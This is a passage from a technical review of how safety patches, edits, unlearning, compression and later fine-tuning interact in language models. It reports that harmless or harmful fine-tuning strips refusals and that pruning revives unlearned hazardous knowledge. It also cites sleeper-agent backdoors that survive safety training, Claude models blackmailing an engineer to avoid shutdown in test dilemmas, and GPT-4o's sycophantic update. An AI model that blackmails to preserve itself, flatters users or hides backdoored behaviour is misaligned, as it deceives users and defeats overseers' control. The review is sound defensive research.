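Replay mixes examples from an earlier patch into the training data for a later one, so training penalises the model for losing the earlier behaviour while it learns the new one. It serves roughly the same purpose as a record of earlier keys in a locate-then-edit method, but uses examples instead of vectors. In the two-patch test, Arif and colleagues mixed in 50 per cent of the toxicity samples during the bias stage.

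The paper recommends sequential training with replay as the best compromise and says that it limits the forgetting of the toxicity patch. Its own comparison doesn't support the claim about forgetting. The toxic rate was 58 per cent both with and without replay, and the average worst toxicity was 0.50 with it and 0.51 without it. Replay did reduce gendered sentences from 9 to 3 per cent. It also made the text more fluent, lowering perplexity on the toxicity prompts from 15.5 to 7.5. A more suitable mixture might protect the earlier patch, as the paper suggests.

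The appendix describes sequential training both with and without replay for the three-patch test, but the results contain only one sequential row, which isn't labeled as either version. So there is no evidence on whether replay helps when a model receives a third patch, when forgetting became severe.

Averaging prefixes fails for a more basic reason, which is that training finds a set of vectors that works but doesn't ensure that the midpoint between two such sets also works. Each prefix also starts from a different written instruction, so vectors in the same position in two prefixes may be unrelated. Unlike batch editing, averaging isn't designed to fit all the changes at once.

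The comparison doesn't include a prefix trained on all three problems at once, which would be the closest equivalent of batch editing and would show whether 50 vectors are enough for all three behaviours. The stacked results suggest that capacity is not the main limit, since stacking led to more forgetting with 150 vectors than sequential training did with 50. Arif and colleagues propose giving each risk its own capacity as a possible remedy, but stacking already does a version of this.

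### Measuring how different kinds of change combine

Developers also combine safety work with other kinds of changes. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama-3 8B. Each editing test used ten batches of 50 ZsRE edits. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge that could help someone build biological or cyber weapons. The WMDP benchmark tests for this knowledge with 3,260 four-choice questions, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 per cent. The original model scored 58 per cent.

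Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits than the usual 16. Both alter the weights in which edits and patches are stored, although neither is meant to change any particular answer.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues propose two measures for a pair of changes, A and B. Write *s*(A, B) for a score between 0 and 1 when A comes before B. Then

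order-free error = 1 − max[s(A, B), s(B, A)]

order sensitivity = |s(A, B) − s(B, A)|

The error is how far the score falls short in the better order, and the sensitivity is the difference between the scores in the two orders. For changes that can be applied at different strengths, the paper plots a curve of scores for each order. The error is then the area above the higher curve, and the sensitivity is the area between the curves.

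The printed formula for order-free error uses the minimum where the text has the maximum, and the reported results show that the maximum is correct. Edit success was 0.95 when the researchers pruned the model with a method called Wanda and then edited it with MEMIT, and 0.70 in the opposite order. The reported error is 0.05, which is 1 minus the larger value. Using the smaller value would have given 0.30.

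For unlearning, where a low score is better, the reported error is simply the lower of the two hazardous-knowledge scores.

The error can therefore be low even when the edits fail completely in one order. LoRA edits combined with one of the unlearning methods have an error of 0.00 and a sensitivity of 1.00, meaning that every edit worked in one order and none in the other. The sensitivity doesn't record which order was better, and neither measure includes a comparison with a fresh model, so they can't detect blocking on their own. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also report results for each method used alone, which provide that comparison.

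### Editing combined with unlearning

The study compared three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the correct words in hazardous texts less likely. Gradient difference does the same but also trains the model to keep predicting ordinary text. RMU disturbs the model's internal vectors at one layer when the input concerns a hazardous topic. The next table shows edit success as a percentage, calculated from the two measures, with the better order first in each cell.

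| Unlearning method | Fine-tuning edits | MEMIT edits | LoRA edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gradient difference | 99 / 32 | 93 / 53 | 100 / 44 |
| RMU | 100 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

MEMIT's edits and RMU's unlearning both held in either order. Hazardous-knowledge accuracy was 29.3 per cent when MEMIT came before RMU and 30.1 per cent when it came after, compared with 29 per cent for RMU alone. An instruction-trained version of the same model gave a similar result, with edit success of at least 89 per cent in both orders.

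MEMIT's edits did better alongside RMU than on a fresh model, where they scored 89 per cent, but the difference is probably noise. MEMIT followed by 8-bit quantisation, which hardly changes a model, scored 94 per cent. Differences of about five points in these results are therefore not worth interpreting.

In the main test, RMU and MEMIT changed neighbouring layers, which might have prevented interference. To check, Kolbeinsson and colleagues made both methods change the same layers and got about the same results. They conclude that the methods coexist because each is precise and the two sets of knowledge are unrelated, which is consistent with the key-value picture. The ZsRE edits have nothing to do with weapons, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer corrects a fact about a virus in a model that has unlearned virology. That would be a harder test and closer to the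 cases where conflicts matter.

Unlearning by gradient ascent blocked later edits, but it also damaged the model more broadly. Fine-tuning succeeded on 99 per cent of edits to a fresh model, but on at most 7 per cent when combined with gradient ascent, whichever came first. Nearly all the edits made after unlearning must therefore have failed. The unlearned model already had a perplexity too large to compute, so this is closer to collapse than to a conflict between two specific changes. The model still scored 50 per cent on MMLU, down from 62, so a developer who checked only that test might have thought it usable.

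With gradient difference as the unlearning method, edits worked well in one order and much less well in the other. Unlearning after editing most likely destroyed many of the edits, since gradient difference retrains half of the model's layers, but the two measures alone cannot confirm which order was worse.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also say that, apart from gradient ascent, editing did not disrupt unlearning, but their figures contain an exception. When they combined gradient difference with LoRA edits, hazardous-knowledge accuracy was 30 per cent in the better order and about 54 per cent in the worse one. The original model scored 58 per cent, so in the worse order the final model had nearly all the hazardous knowledge. Either the edits undid the unlearning, which would be an override, or they largely prevented it, which would be blocking. The edits concerned unrelated facts, so neither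 outcome was intended.

### Compression after an edit

Compressing a model can unintentionally undo edits. SparseGPT is a pruning method, and GPTQ and AWQ are quantisation methods. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Compression | Order | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit only | 99 | 89 | 100 |
| SparseGPT, 45% of weights removed | Edit first | 64 | 62 | 36 |
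| SparseGPT, 45% of weights removed | Compress first | 96 | 62 | 64 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | Edit first | 79 | 84 | 58 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | Compress first | 44 | 81 | 21 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | Edit first | 95 | 93 | 91 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | Compress first | 99 | 92 | 100 |

Pruning after LoRA editing removed almost two-thirds of the edits. The same amount of pruning on an unedited model lowered its MMLU score only from 62 to 54 per cent, so the edits were much more fragile than the model's general knowledge. This may be because an edit consists of many small weight changes, which pruning removes or adjusts along with everything else. Quantising the model to 4 bits with AWQ did little harm. At 3 bits, only 46 per cent of earlier LoRA edits survived, while edits made after quantisation all worked.

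The best order depends on the methods. Compressing before editing is usually safer with pruning, but editing first is usually safer with GPTQ.

LoRA edit success fell from 100 per cent on a fresh model to 21 per cent on one compressed with GPTQ. The first compression may have blocked the edits from taking hold. But most compressed models have to be decompressed before they can be edited, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again afterwards. This second compression may have removed the edits. Testing the model between the edit and the second compression would show which happened.

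Pruning a model to make it cheaper to run can also bring back unlearned knowledge. Gradient difference reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 26 per cent. Pruning the model with Wanda then raised it to 35 per cent with a quarter of the weights removed and to 46 per cent with 45 per cent removed. A model pruned to that degree without any unlearning scored 50 per cent, so pruning had restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The same pruning after RMU left accuracy at 29 per cent, and SparseGPT after gradient difference left it at 28, so the weakness is specific to the combination of gradient difference and Wanda. The paper's discussion doesn't mention the reversal, and describes pruning after unlearning as the better order for this method.

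Compressing a model first can make unlearning less effective. With RMU and 4-bit GPTQ, accuracy on the hazardous questions was about 45 per cent when compression came first and 27 per cent when unlearning came first. With RMU alone, it was 29 per cent. This looks like blocking, with the same caveat about the second compression.

The example the paper uses most to show that order matters is less convincing. Applying MEMIT edits and then pruning 25 per cent of the weights with Wanda gave the success of 0.70 mentioned above, against 0.95 in the opposite order. Yet heavier pruning did less harm, with success of 0.85 at 35 per cent and 0.75 at 45 per cent. The same pair of methods showed almost no order effect on Mistral 7B or Yi 1.5 9B, so the 0.70 is probably a quirk of one configuration. The losses with fine-tuning and LoRA are better evidence, because they grow steadily as more weights are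 pruned.

### Three different changes on one model

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied Wanda, MEMIT and RMU to one model in all six possible orders. Edit success stayed between 93 and 99.5 per cent on the base model but ranged from 74.8 to 99.1 per cent on the instruction-trained version, where MMLU scores varied by only about five points.

They advise compressing first, then unlearning, and editing last. The results don't clearly support this. On the instruction-trained model, the two orders that ended with editing had success rates of 86.0 and 86.7 per cent, while pruning, editing and then unlearning had 99.1 per cent. But that order was the worst for unlearning, leaving hazardous-knowledge accuracy at 34.7 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best order.

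The clearest pattern across both versions is that pruning first left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 31 to 35 per cent, compared with 26 to 28 per cent for every other order. Pruning early therefore seems to have made the unlearning slightly less effective. A developer whose priority is removing hazardous knowledge might prefer to start with another step, even if the edits then work somewhat less well. These are single runs on two closely related models, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on their own model before relying on any fixed order.

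### Repeated unlearning requests

A developer may also make several unlearning requests in a row, for instance after finding one hazardous topic after another. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran five successive unlearning requests and compared them with the five successive edits discussed earlier, which caused small losses. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B with four-choice questions, but give only one set of figures for all three models. The table shows percentage accuracy on the questions about each fact.

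| Fact | After request 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned fact 1 | 54.2 | 37.7 | 40.5 | 34.3 | 27.2 |
| Unlearned fact 2 | | 45.1 | 37.8 | 31.5 | 25.2 |
| Unlearned fact 3 | | | 43.2 | 36.0 | 28.8 |
| Unlearned fact 4 | | | | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Unlearned fact 5 | | | | | 34.2 |
| Edited fact 1 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The score for the first edited fact fell by 1.5 points after four more edits. The score for the first unlearned fact fell by 27 points after four more unlearning requests, to about the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The edits therefore mostly did not interfere with one another, while each unlearning request affected the facts targeted by earlier requests.

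Luo and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as damage, but whether it counts as an override depends on which answers were scored as correct. Their version of unlearning trains the model to replace an old answer with a new one and keep the new one. If the new answers were scored as correct, the later requests did override the earlier ones. If the original answers were scored as correct, a fall towards 25 per cent would indicate successful forgetting, and the later requests completed the forgetting that the earlier ones had left incomplete. Which answers were used is unclear from the description of the sequence, but the paper's account of its method fits the first reading better.

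There are also hints of proactive interference. Each new unlearned fact started lower than the one before it, from 54.2 per cent for the first down to 34.2 for the fifth. New edits showed no such trend, starting at 55, 48, 62, 50 and 57 per cent. If high scores count as success, unlearning became less effective with each request. But Luo and colleagues did not apply the later requests to fresh models, so the study can't establish that earlier changes blocked later ones. The later facts may simply have been harder to unlearn.

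They offer a possible explanation based on the singular components of the weight matrices. In their analysis, editing mostly rotates these components slightly and changes their strength a little, while unlearning sharply weakens some of them. If each request weakens components that other facts also use, the losses would build up in the way the table shows. But the analysis covers only single interventions, and they did not track the singular values across the five requests.

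In the same paper's main experiments, which tested one change at a time, unlearning by contrast did less damage than editing to knowledge of unrelated subjects, and accuracy there stayed between 63 and 82 per cent. A developer who chose unlearning for that stability might then find that a series of requests disturbed the earlier ones far more than a series of edits would have. The main experiments measured unrelated knowledge, while the sequential test measured facts that had already been changed. A fuller test would record, after every request, how often the model gives the original answer and how often it gives the replacement. Without both measurements, a developer cannot tell whether a hazardous fact has become harder to recover or the model has only lost the safe answer meant to replace it.

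## What later fine-tuning does to earlier patches, and when earlier training resists

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a patched model for a particular job, such as writing database queries or summarising chats. They usually don't intend to change what it refuses, but the fine-tuning can weaken its refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

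In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) credit a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning on about 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs could undo a model's safety training. The 2023 paper also showed that ordinary instruction data could weaken it.

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves. They trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, mixing in safe answers to up to 7,774 harmful prompts, and then fine-tuned the model again on other data. The table gives harmfulness scores in per cent, where lower is safer.

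| Later fine-tuning | No safe answers | 1,000 safe answers | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 21.7 | 3.3 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 general instructions | 55.3 | 56.3 | 32.3 |
| SAMSum, 16,000 chat summaries | 55.7 | 48.7 | 29.7 |
| 100 list-format examples from Alpaca | 79.0 | 77.0 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3 | 76.3 | 64.0 |

The column without safe answers matters because fine-tuning also changes a model that never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, the full set of safe answers lowered the score by 60 points. The difference was 23 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 26 after SAMSum, so harmless fine-tuning removed more than half of the effect. With only 1,000 safe answers, fine-tuning on Alpaca removed all of it. The 100 list-format examples did about as much damage as the 100 harmful ones, although they contain nothing harmful.

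Hsiung and colleagues attribute the damage to similarity between the safety data and the later data, measured on the model's internal vectors. The evidence is mixed. With 5,000 safe answers, the score after training on Alpaca was 44.7 per cent when the answers were those most similar to Alpaca and 39.7 per cent when they were the least similar. But with 1,000 safe answers, a random selection did worse than either the most or the least similar ones. The paper's largest gap, 10.3 points, comes from a test that also mixed safety examples into the later training. The amount of safety data made a clearer difference than its similarity to the later data.

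Commercially trained models lose refusals too. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured the percentage of malicious instructions that models failed to refuse.

| Model | Before | After maths | After database queries | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 7.6 | 18.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 45.2 |

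GPT-4.1 went from 0 to 12.4 per cent after fine-tuning on database queries through OpenAI's service. All of these overrides are partial, and their size depends heavily on the task.

Models that people share online show a less regular pattern. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks. The Llama derivatives scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. That average includes the raw Llama model, which is not a later fine-tune because it predates instruction training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and the loss on resisting cyber misuse shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6. One derivative was 6.2 points safer than the original. The Qwen derivatives were slightly safer on average, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell by 20 points.

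The safety score may not capture all of the change. A Llama derivative whose makers deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower than the original, so either the original rarely refused or refusals barely affect the score.

### Whether edited facts survive

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them on common-sense reasoning questions. The table shows the success rate (%) of 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

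| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1 → 85.3 | 99.3 → 81.7 | 68.3 → 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.9 → 45.2 | 93.1 → 55.1 | 66.6 → 48.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 → 46.0 | 93.2 → 51.5 | 71.2 → 53.0 |

After fine-tuning, MEMIT kept between 58 and 90 per cent of its starting success rate, AlphaEdit between 55 and 82, and MEND about 74. MEMIT's good result on Llama-2 partly reflects selection, since only half of its edits worked initially and those were probably the sturdier ones.

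A plain gradient step changes a matrix only along the keys that the training text produces, so fine-tuning on ordinary text should leave the directions that such text hardly uses mostly alone. This makes it doubtful that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile for the reason Cheng and colleagues suggest, which is that the edits lie in those directions and fine-tuning can therefore overwrite them without penalty.

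Training all the weights instead of an adapter affected models very differently. MEMIT's edit success on GPT-J barely changed, from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent, while AlphaEdit's on Llama-2 fell from 93.2 to 24.4 per cent. On CounterFact, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 scored between 47 and 49 per cent in five of the six combinations of method and number of edits. An unedited Llama-2 scored 20 per cent on a sample of the same test, so the fine-tuned model had not simply returned to its old answers. Its scores were close to the 50 per cent expected from random ranking, which suggests general disruption of the model.

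The paper's headline figure is that 25.3 per cent of successful edits failed after fine-tuning, in a test with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J. That doesn't match the fall in overall success in the same test, from 89.8 to 50.0 per cent, because losing a quarter of the successes could only have lowered it to about 67 per cent. The two figures presumably use different thresholds for counting an edit as successful.

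Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. Editing reduced recall of the original facts from 100 to about 80 per cent, where it stayed through four kinds of fine-tuning. The edited facts faded more, even though the model had initially given them a probability above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the original facts. A model's confidence in an edit is therefore a poor guide to how long the edit will last.

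How much the edits faded also depended on how similar the later data was to them. ROME's edits survived best when the later data was short factual statements like the edits themselves, and worst when it was web text, film reviews or instructions. By contrast, edits made with MALMEN, a relative of MEND, held up as well as the original knowledge except when the later data was factual statements.

Wen and Zhang found that edits survived fine-tuning as well as original facts did when they trained only the layers after the fortieth of the model's 48, which left the edited layer unchanged. Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Llama-2, reporting that 1,000 AlphaEdit edits scored 90.6 per cent when every layer was fine-tuned and 60.3 per cent when the edited layers stayed fixed. But the 90.6 may be a GPT-2 XL result, since it is identical to the paper's main result for that model.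 The main results for Llama-2 are 52.4 per cent with LoRA and 56.9 per cent with DoRA. Compared with those figures, keeping the edited layers fixed helped slightly.

### Why the cause of a loss is hard to isolate

A fine-tuning run changes many things at once, unlike a controlled pair of edits. A set of database exercises, for instance, has a new topic and a fixed answer format, and contains only requests the model should fulfil. If refusals weaken after training on them, any of these could be the cause, as could the number of weight updates.

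Wen and Zhang controlled for some of this. They removed any text that shared keywords with the tested facts, so the later data could not contradict an edit directly, and for each task they stopped every run at the same level of performance. But their four tasks differ in format, length and purpose all at once. Results from the public models in Han and Takahashi's audit are even harder to interpret, because many of the models' makers did not fully document what they trained on. Fine-tuning studies can therefore show that a patch weakened, and roughly by how much, but they can seldom show which property of the later data weakened it.

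### Repairing refusals afterwards

A developer can add a repair patch to the fine-tuned model instead of repeating the whole safety training. The smallest such patch uses a single example. Zhang and colleagues began with 256 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. An algorithm searched for the pair that would bring the model closest to its original behaviour on harmful prompts while keeping its new behaviour on the task. It selected a question about bypassing security checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal. Training on this pair ten times took a minute or two.

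After models were fine-tuned on the three harmless tasks in the earlier table, the repair cut the rate of unrefused malicious instructions to zero on Llama, 9–10 per cent on Qwen and 16–19 per cent on Mistral. Task scores fell by at most 0.3 points. On Llama, the repair also reversed the effect of training on 100 harmful examples, which had raised the rate to 95.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weight changes that restore refusals, which lie mostly along a few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training.

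In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested the single-example repair under heavier training, which updated every weight for five passes over the data. Their own method prepares one patch in advance to repair every customer's fine-tune of the same base model. It alternates between two steps. The first trains the model a little further on harmful and ordinary data, which weakens its refusals. The second freezes the weakened model and trains a small adapter to restore the refusals without harming ordinary tasks. The adapter therefore has to work on a series of increasingly damaged models. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts.

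| Harmful fine-tuning | Model | No repair | Single example | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 67 | 100 |
| 1,000 examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 13 | 100 |
| 100 examples | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 36 | 100 |
| 500 examples | Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 53 | 100 |
| 1,000 examples | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The single example failed almost completely after training on the largest harmful set, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that it works regardless of how many harmful examples came before. The three sets come from different sources, so the rows differ in more than the number of harmful examples.

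Adding TRACE's adapter to models trained on harmless tasks changed their task scores by no more than half a point, so the repair coexisted with the customer's fine-tuning. Some rival repairs overrode the fine-tuning. SafeDelta, for example, removes parts of a customer's weight changes that it identifies as unsafe. On a Llama model trained on both maths problems and harmful examples, it raised the share of safe responses from 12 to 98 per cent but cut maths accuracy from 40 to 2 per cent.

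Han and Takahashi's repair needs no training at all. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model, average its internal vectors for each group and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction *v* associated with harmful requests. The patch then changes each affected weight matrix *W* by

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

The patch amplifies the matrix's existing output along *v* by a proportion λ, usually 0.2 for the small models. A developer computes the patch once and can add it to any fine-tune of the same original model, or remove it later. For the Llama derivatives, it raised the safety score by 8.5 points, more than the average loss of 4.9. It recovered about 55 per cent of the loss averaged over safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability.

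### Suppressed or erased

A suppressed behaviour is still in the weights but doesn't reach the output, while the model would have to learn an erased one again. The single-example repair looks like strong evidence of suppression, because the repaired Llama refused malicious requests of every kind in the test, and one refusal about security checks can't teach a model everything it should refuse.

The repair shows that the model could still recognise harmful requests, but not that this ability came from the earlier safety training, since a model can learn which requests are harmful from its original training text. The better control would be to take a model that never had safety training and train it on the same single example. If it then refused just as widely, we could infer little about the earlier patch from the repair.

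Some of the results look more like new learning than restoration. Mistral failed to refuse 23.6 per cent of malicious instructions before any fine-tuning and 16–19 per cent after the repair, so the example added refusals that the original model didn't have. Han and Takahashi's patch raised the Qwen derivatives above the original model's safety score, although on average they had lost no safety. TRACE's success doesn't show that refusals were suppressed rather than erased, because its adapter learns refusals from a large training set and could supply them to a model that had none left.

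Research on facts can separate the two cases more clearly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. They argue that the first steps of training on a new task disrupt how the model applies its knowledge to the old task. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that this link between knowledge and task is often only a few tokens deep, which would explain why a little fine-tuning breaks it and a little more repairs it.

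Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how such forgetting can happen and then reverse. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with answers (cities, for example) drawn from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. Because the model never saw A during this fine-tuning, the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

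Their explanation builds on the key-value picture. Suppose that every fact's key is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where *μ* is a part that all keys share, *e* is a part specific to one fact, and α sets how much they share. Training on new facts then moves the internal vector *h* of every old fact at roughly the same rate,

dh/dt ≈ −α δ

where *δ* is the average error on the new facts. If the new answers all come from one list, the errors agree, and every old vector shifts towards that list. The old facts stay in the same arrangement relative to one another, but the new answers now outrank them.

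The recovery happens because the model rescales every vector to a fixed length, so a larger common shift leaves less of that length for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm at first, but once the model has learned the individual new facts, it needs that length, and further training removes the shift. Smaller changes specific to each old fact build up throughout training and cause the lasting loss.

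Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average shift from the model's outputs. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text. When they trained it on invented people with random employers and home towns, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered on its own. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Removing the largest singular component from each weight update brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

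This may explain the safety results. Training on database queries rewards an answer every time, which could shift the model towards answering in general and hide its refusals without damaging them. Training on a single refusal might reverse that shift. Longer or more harmful training would also produce lasting changes, which would fit the failure of the single-example repair in the TRACE experiments. However, Palit and colleagues studied facts in small models, so the idea that refusals behave the same way is still a hypothesis.

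After an edit, the original answer can be missing from a model's output and still be in its weights. Wen and Zhang used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it named Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then fine-tuned the model on web text. The probability of "Apple" fell from 99 per cent to below 8, but "Intel" took its place, and "Microsoft" did not return to the top three answers. They conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old fact. Yet Holmov and colleagues' mask brought back most of the original answers in edited models, including GPT-2 XL.

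A natural way to test unlearning is to train the model on the subject again and measure how fast the knowledge returns. Because a capable model learns most subjects quickly, its speed must be compared with that of a similar model that never had the knowledge. Any head start would suggest that some of the knowledge was left over. The pruning results already suggest that some unlearning only suppresses knowledge, since setting weights to zero restored hazardous knowledge without any retraining.

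### Language models that resist alignment

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is fragile because it uses far less text than the original training, and a model tends to return towards what it learned from the larger body of data. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when someone tries to change it. Rebound means that the further safety training has moved a model, the faster reverse training brings it back.

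The theory compares datasets to springs joined end to end. When the same force pulls on all of them, the weaker springs stretch more. For a dataset *D* with |*D*| examples,

|D| × (change in the model's fit to D) ≈ the same for every dataset

If the original text is a million times larger than the safety data, a small disturbance should worsen the fit to the safety data about a million times as much as the fit to the original text. But the derivation assumes a model trained on the original text, the safety data and the new data together. Real fine-tuning uses only the new data, and the order of training affects the result. The formula therefore describes an ideal compromise among the three datasets, similar to batch editing, rather than the effect of training on them one after another.

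To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Returning to earlier behavior was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by lower training error. The gap ranged from clear (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 on another dataset). The two directions also use different answers as training text, so the error may be lower because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

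The rebound experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more original training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the fragility of safety training to elasticity.

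Hsiung and colleagues' results support only part of this. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score by 61 points, to 64 per cent, in the model trained on 7,774 safe answers, and by 55 points, to 76 per cent, in the one trained on 1,000. The model with more safety data lost more safety, but it also had more to lose and still ended up safer. Its advantage was larger after harmless fine-tuning. More safety data may therefore make safety decline faster without making the final model worse, so developers should not treat rebound as a reason to train less on safety.

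### Safeguards built to last, and the cost to later learning

Developers have tried to make safety training withstand later fine-tuning. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the model's internal vectors during safety training to imitate the drift that harmful fine-tuning would cause. It barely helped in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. After fine-tuning on database queries, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 14.6 per cent of malicious instructions with Vaccine and 15.4 per cent without it.

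Other defences work better, but they do so by changing the later training instead of strengthening the earlier patch. BackdoorAlign mixes safety examples marked with a hidden trigger into the later training data. In the same comparison, it lowered the rate from 15.4 to 6.9 per cent, but the score on database queries also fell, from 99.4 to 91.5. The safeguard survived partly by blocking some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. BackdoorAlign also requires control over the later training run, which the maker of an openly released model doesn't have.

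Some earlier training persists through later updates. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that behaviour deliberately implanted in a model can survive later safety training.

A model that has received many updates might also become worse at learning new ones. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence by fine-tuning edited and unedited models on the same reasoning tasks. The edited models scored 6 per cent lower on average with LoRA, 7 per cent lower with DoRA and 15 per cent lower with full fine-tuning. In this report's terms, the earlier edits partly blocked the later training. The losses varied widely between set-ups, with a standard deviation larger than the average for all three methods. Llama-2 accounted for most of the loss under full fine-tuning, scoring 37 per cent lower, whereas GPT-2 XL lost nothing. Thousands of edits can also damage the abilities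 that the reasoning tasks depend on, which would be a simpler explanation for the lower scores than a reduced capacity to learn.

### Narrow patches that never meet in testing

Two patches can also coexist because each affects very little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Broader training, including training the model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas, also improved the audit results.

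Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports a related comparison in which training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3 per cent. The summary also says that 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

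Suppose a developer adds two narrow patches. The first makes a model refuse requests for malware, and its training examples are all direct questions in a chat. The second makes the model finish long programming tasks without stopping to ask for permission. Each patch passes its own test before and after the other is added, so the results meet the definition of coexistence. But neither test includes a long programming task in which one step requires malware. Neither patch was trained for that case, and the model could follow the first patch, the second or neither.

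Broader patches would be more likely to cover such a case, but they would also overlap more, so conflicts between them should be easier to provoke and find. This is an inference from Kutasov and colleagues' results, which concern one kind of training at a time. How long the benefits of broad training last is a separate question. In its work on having Claude automate alignment training, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

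## What developers have reported after updating deployed models

Companies also update chatbots that people are already using, and occasionally a company publicly explains what went wrong with its own update. Unlike the experiments described so far, these case reports cover current models under real conditions, but nobody ran a matching copy of the model with one change left out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

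On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

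OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its post-mortem on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a fuller explanation in which several changes acted together.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to its training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it for launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

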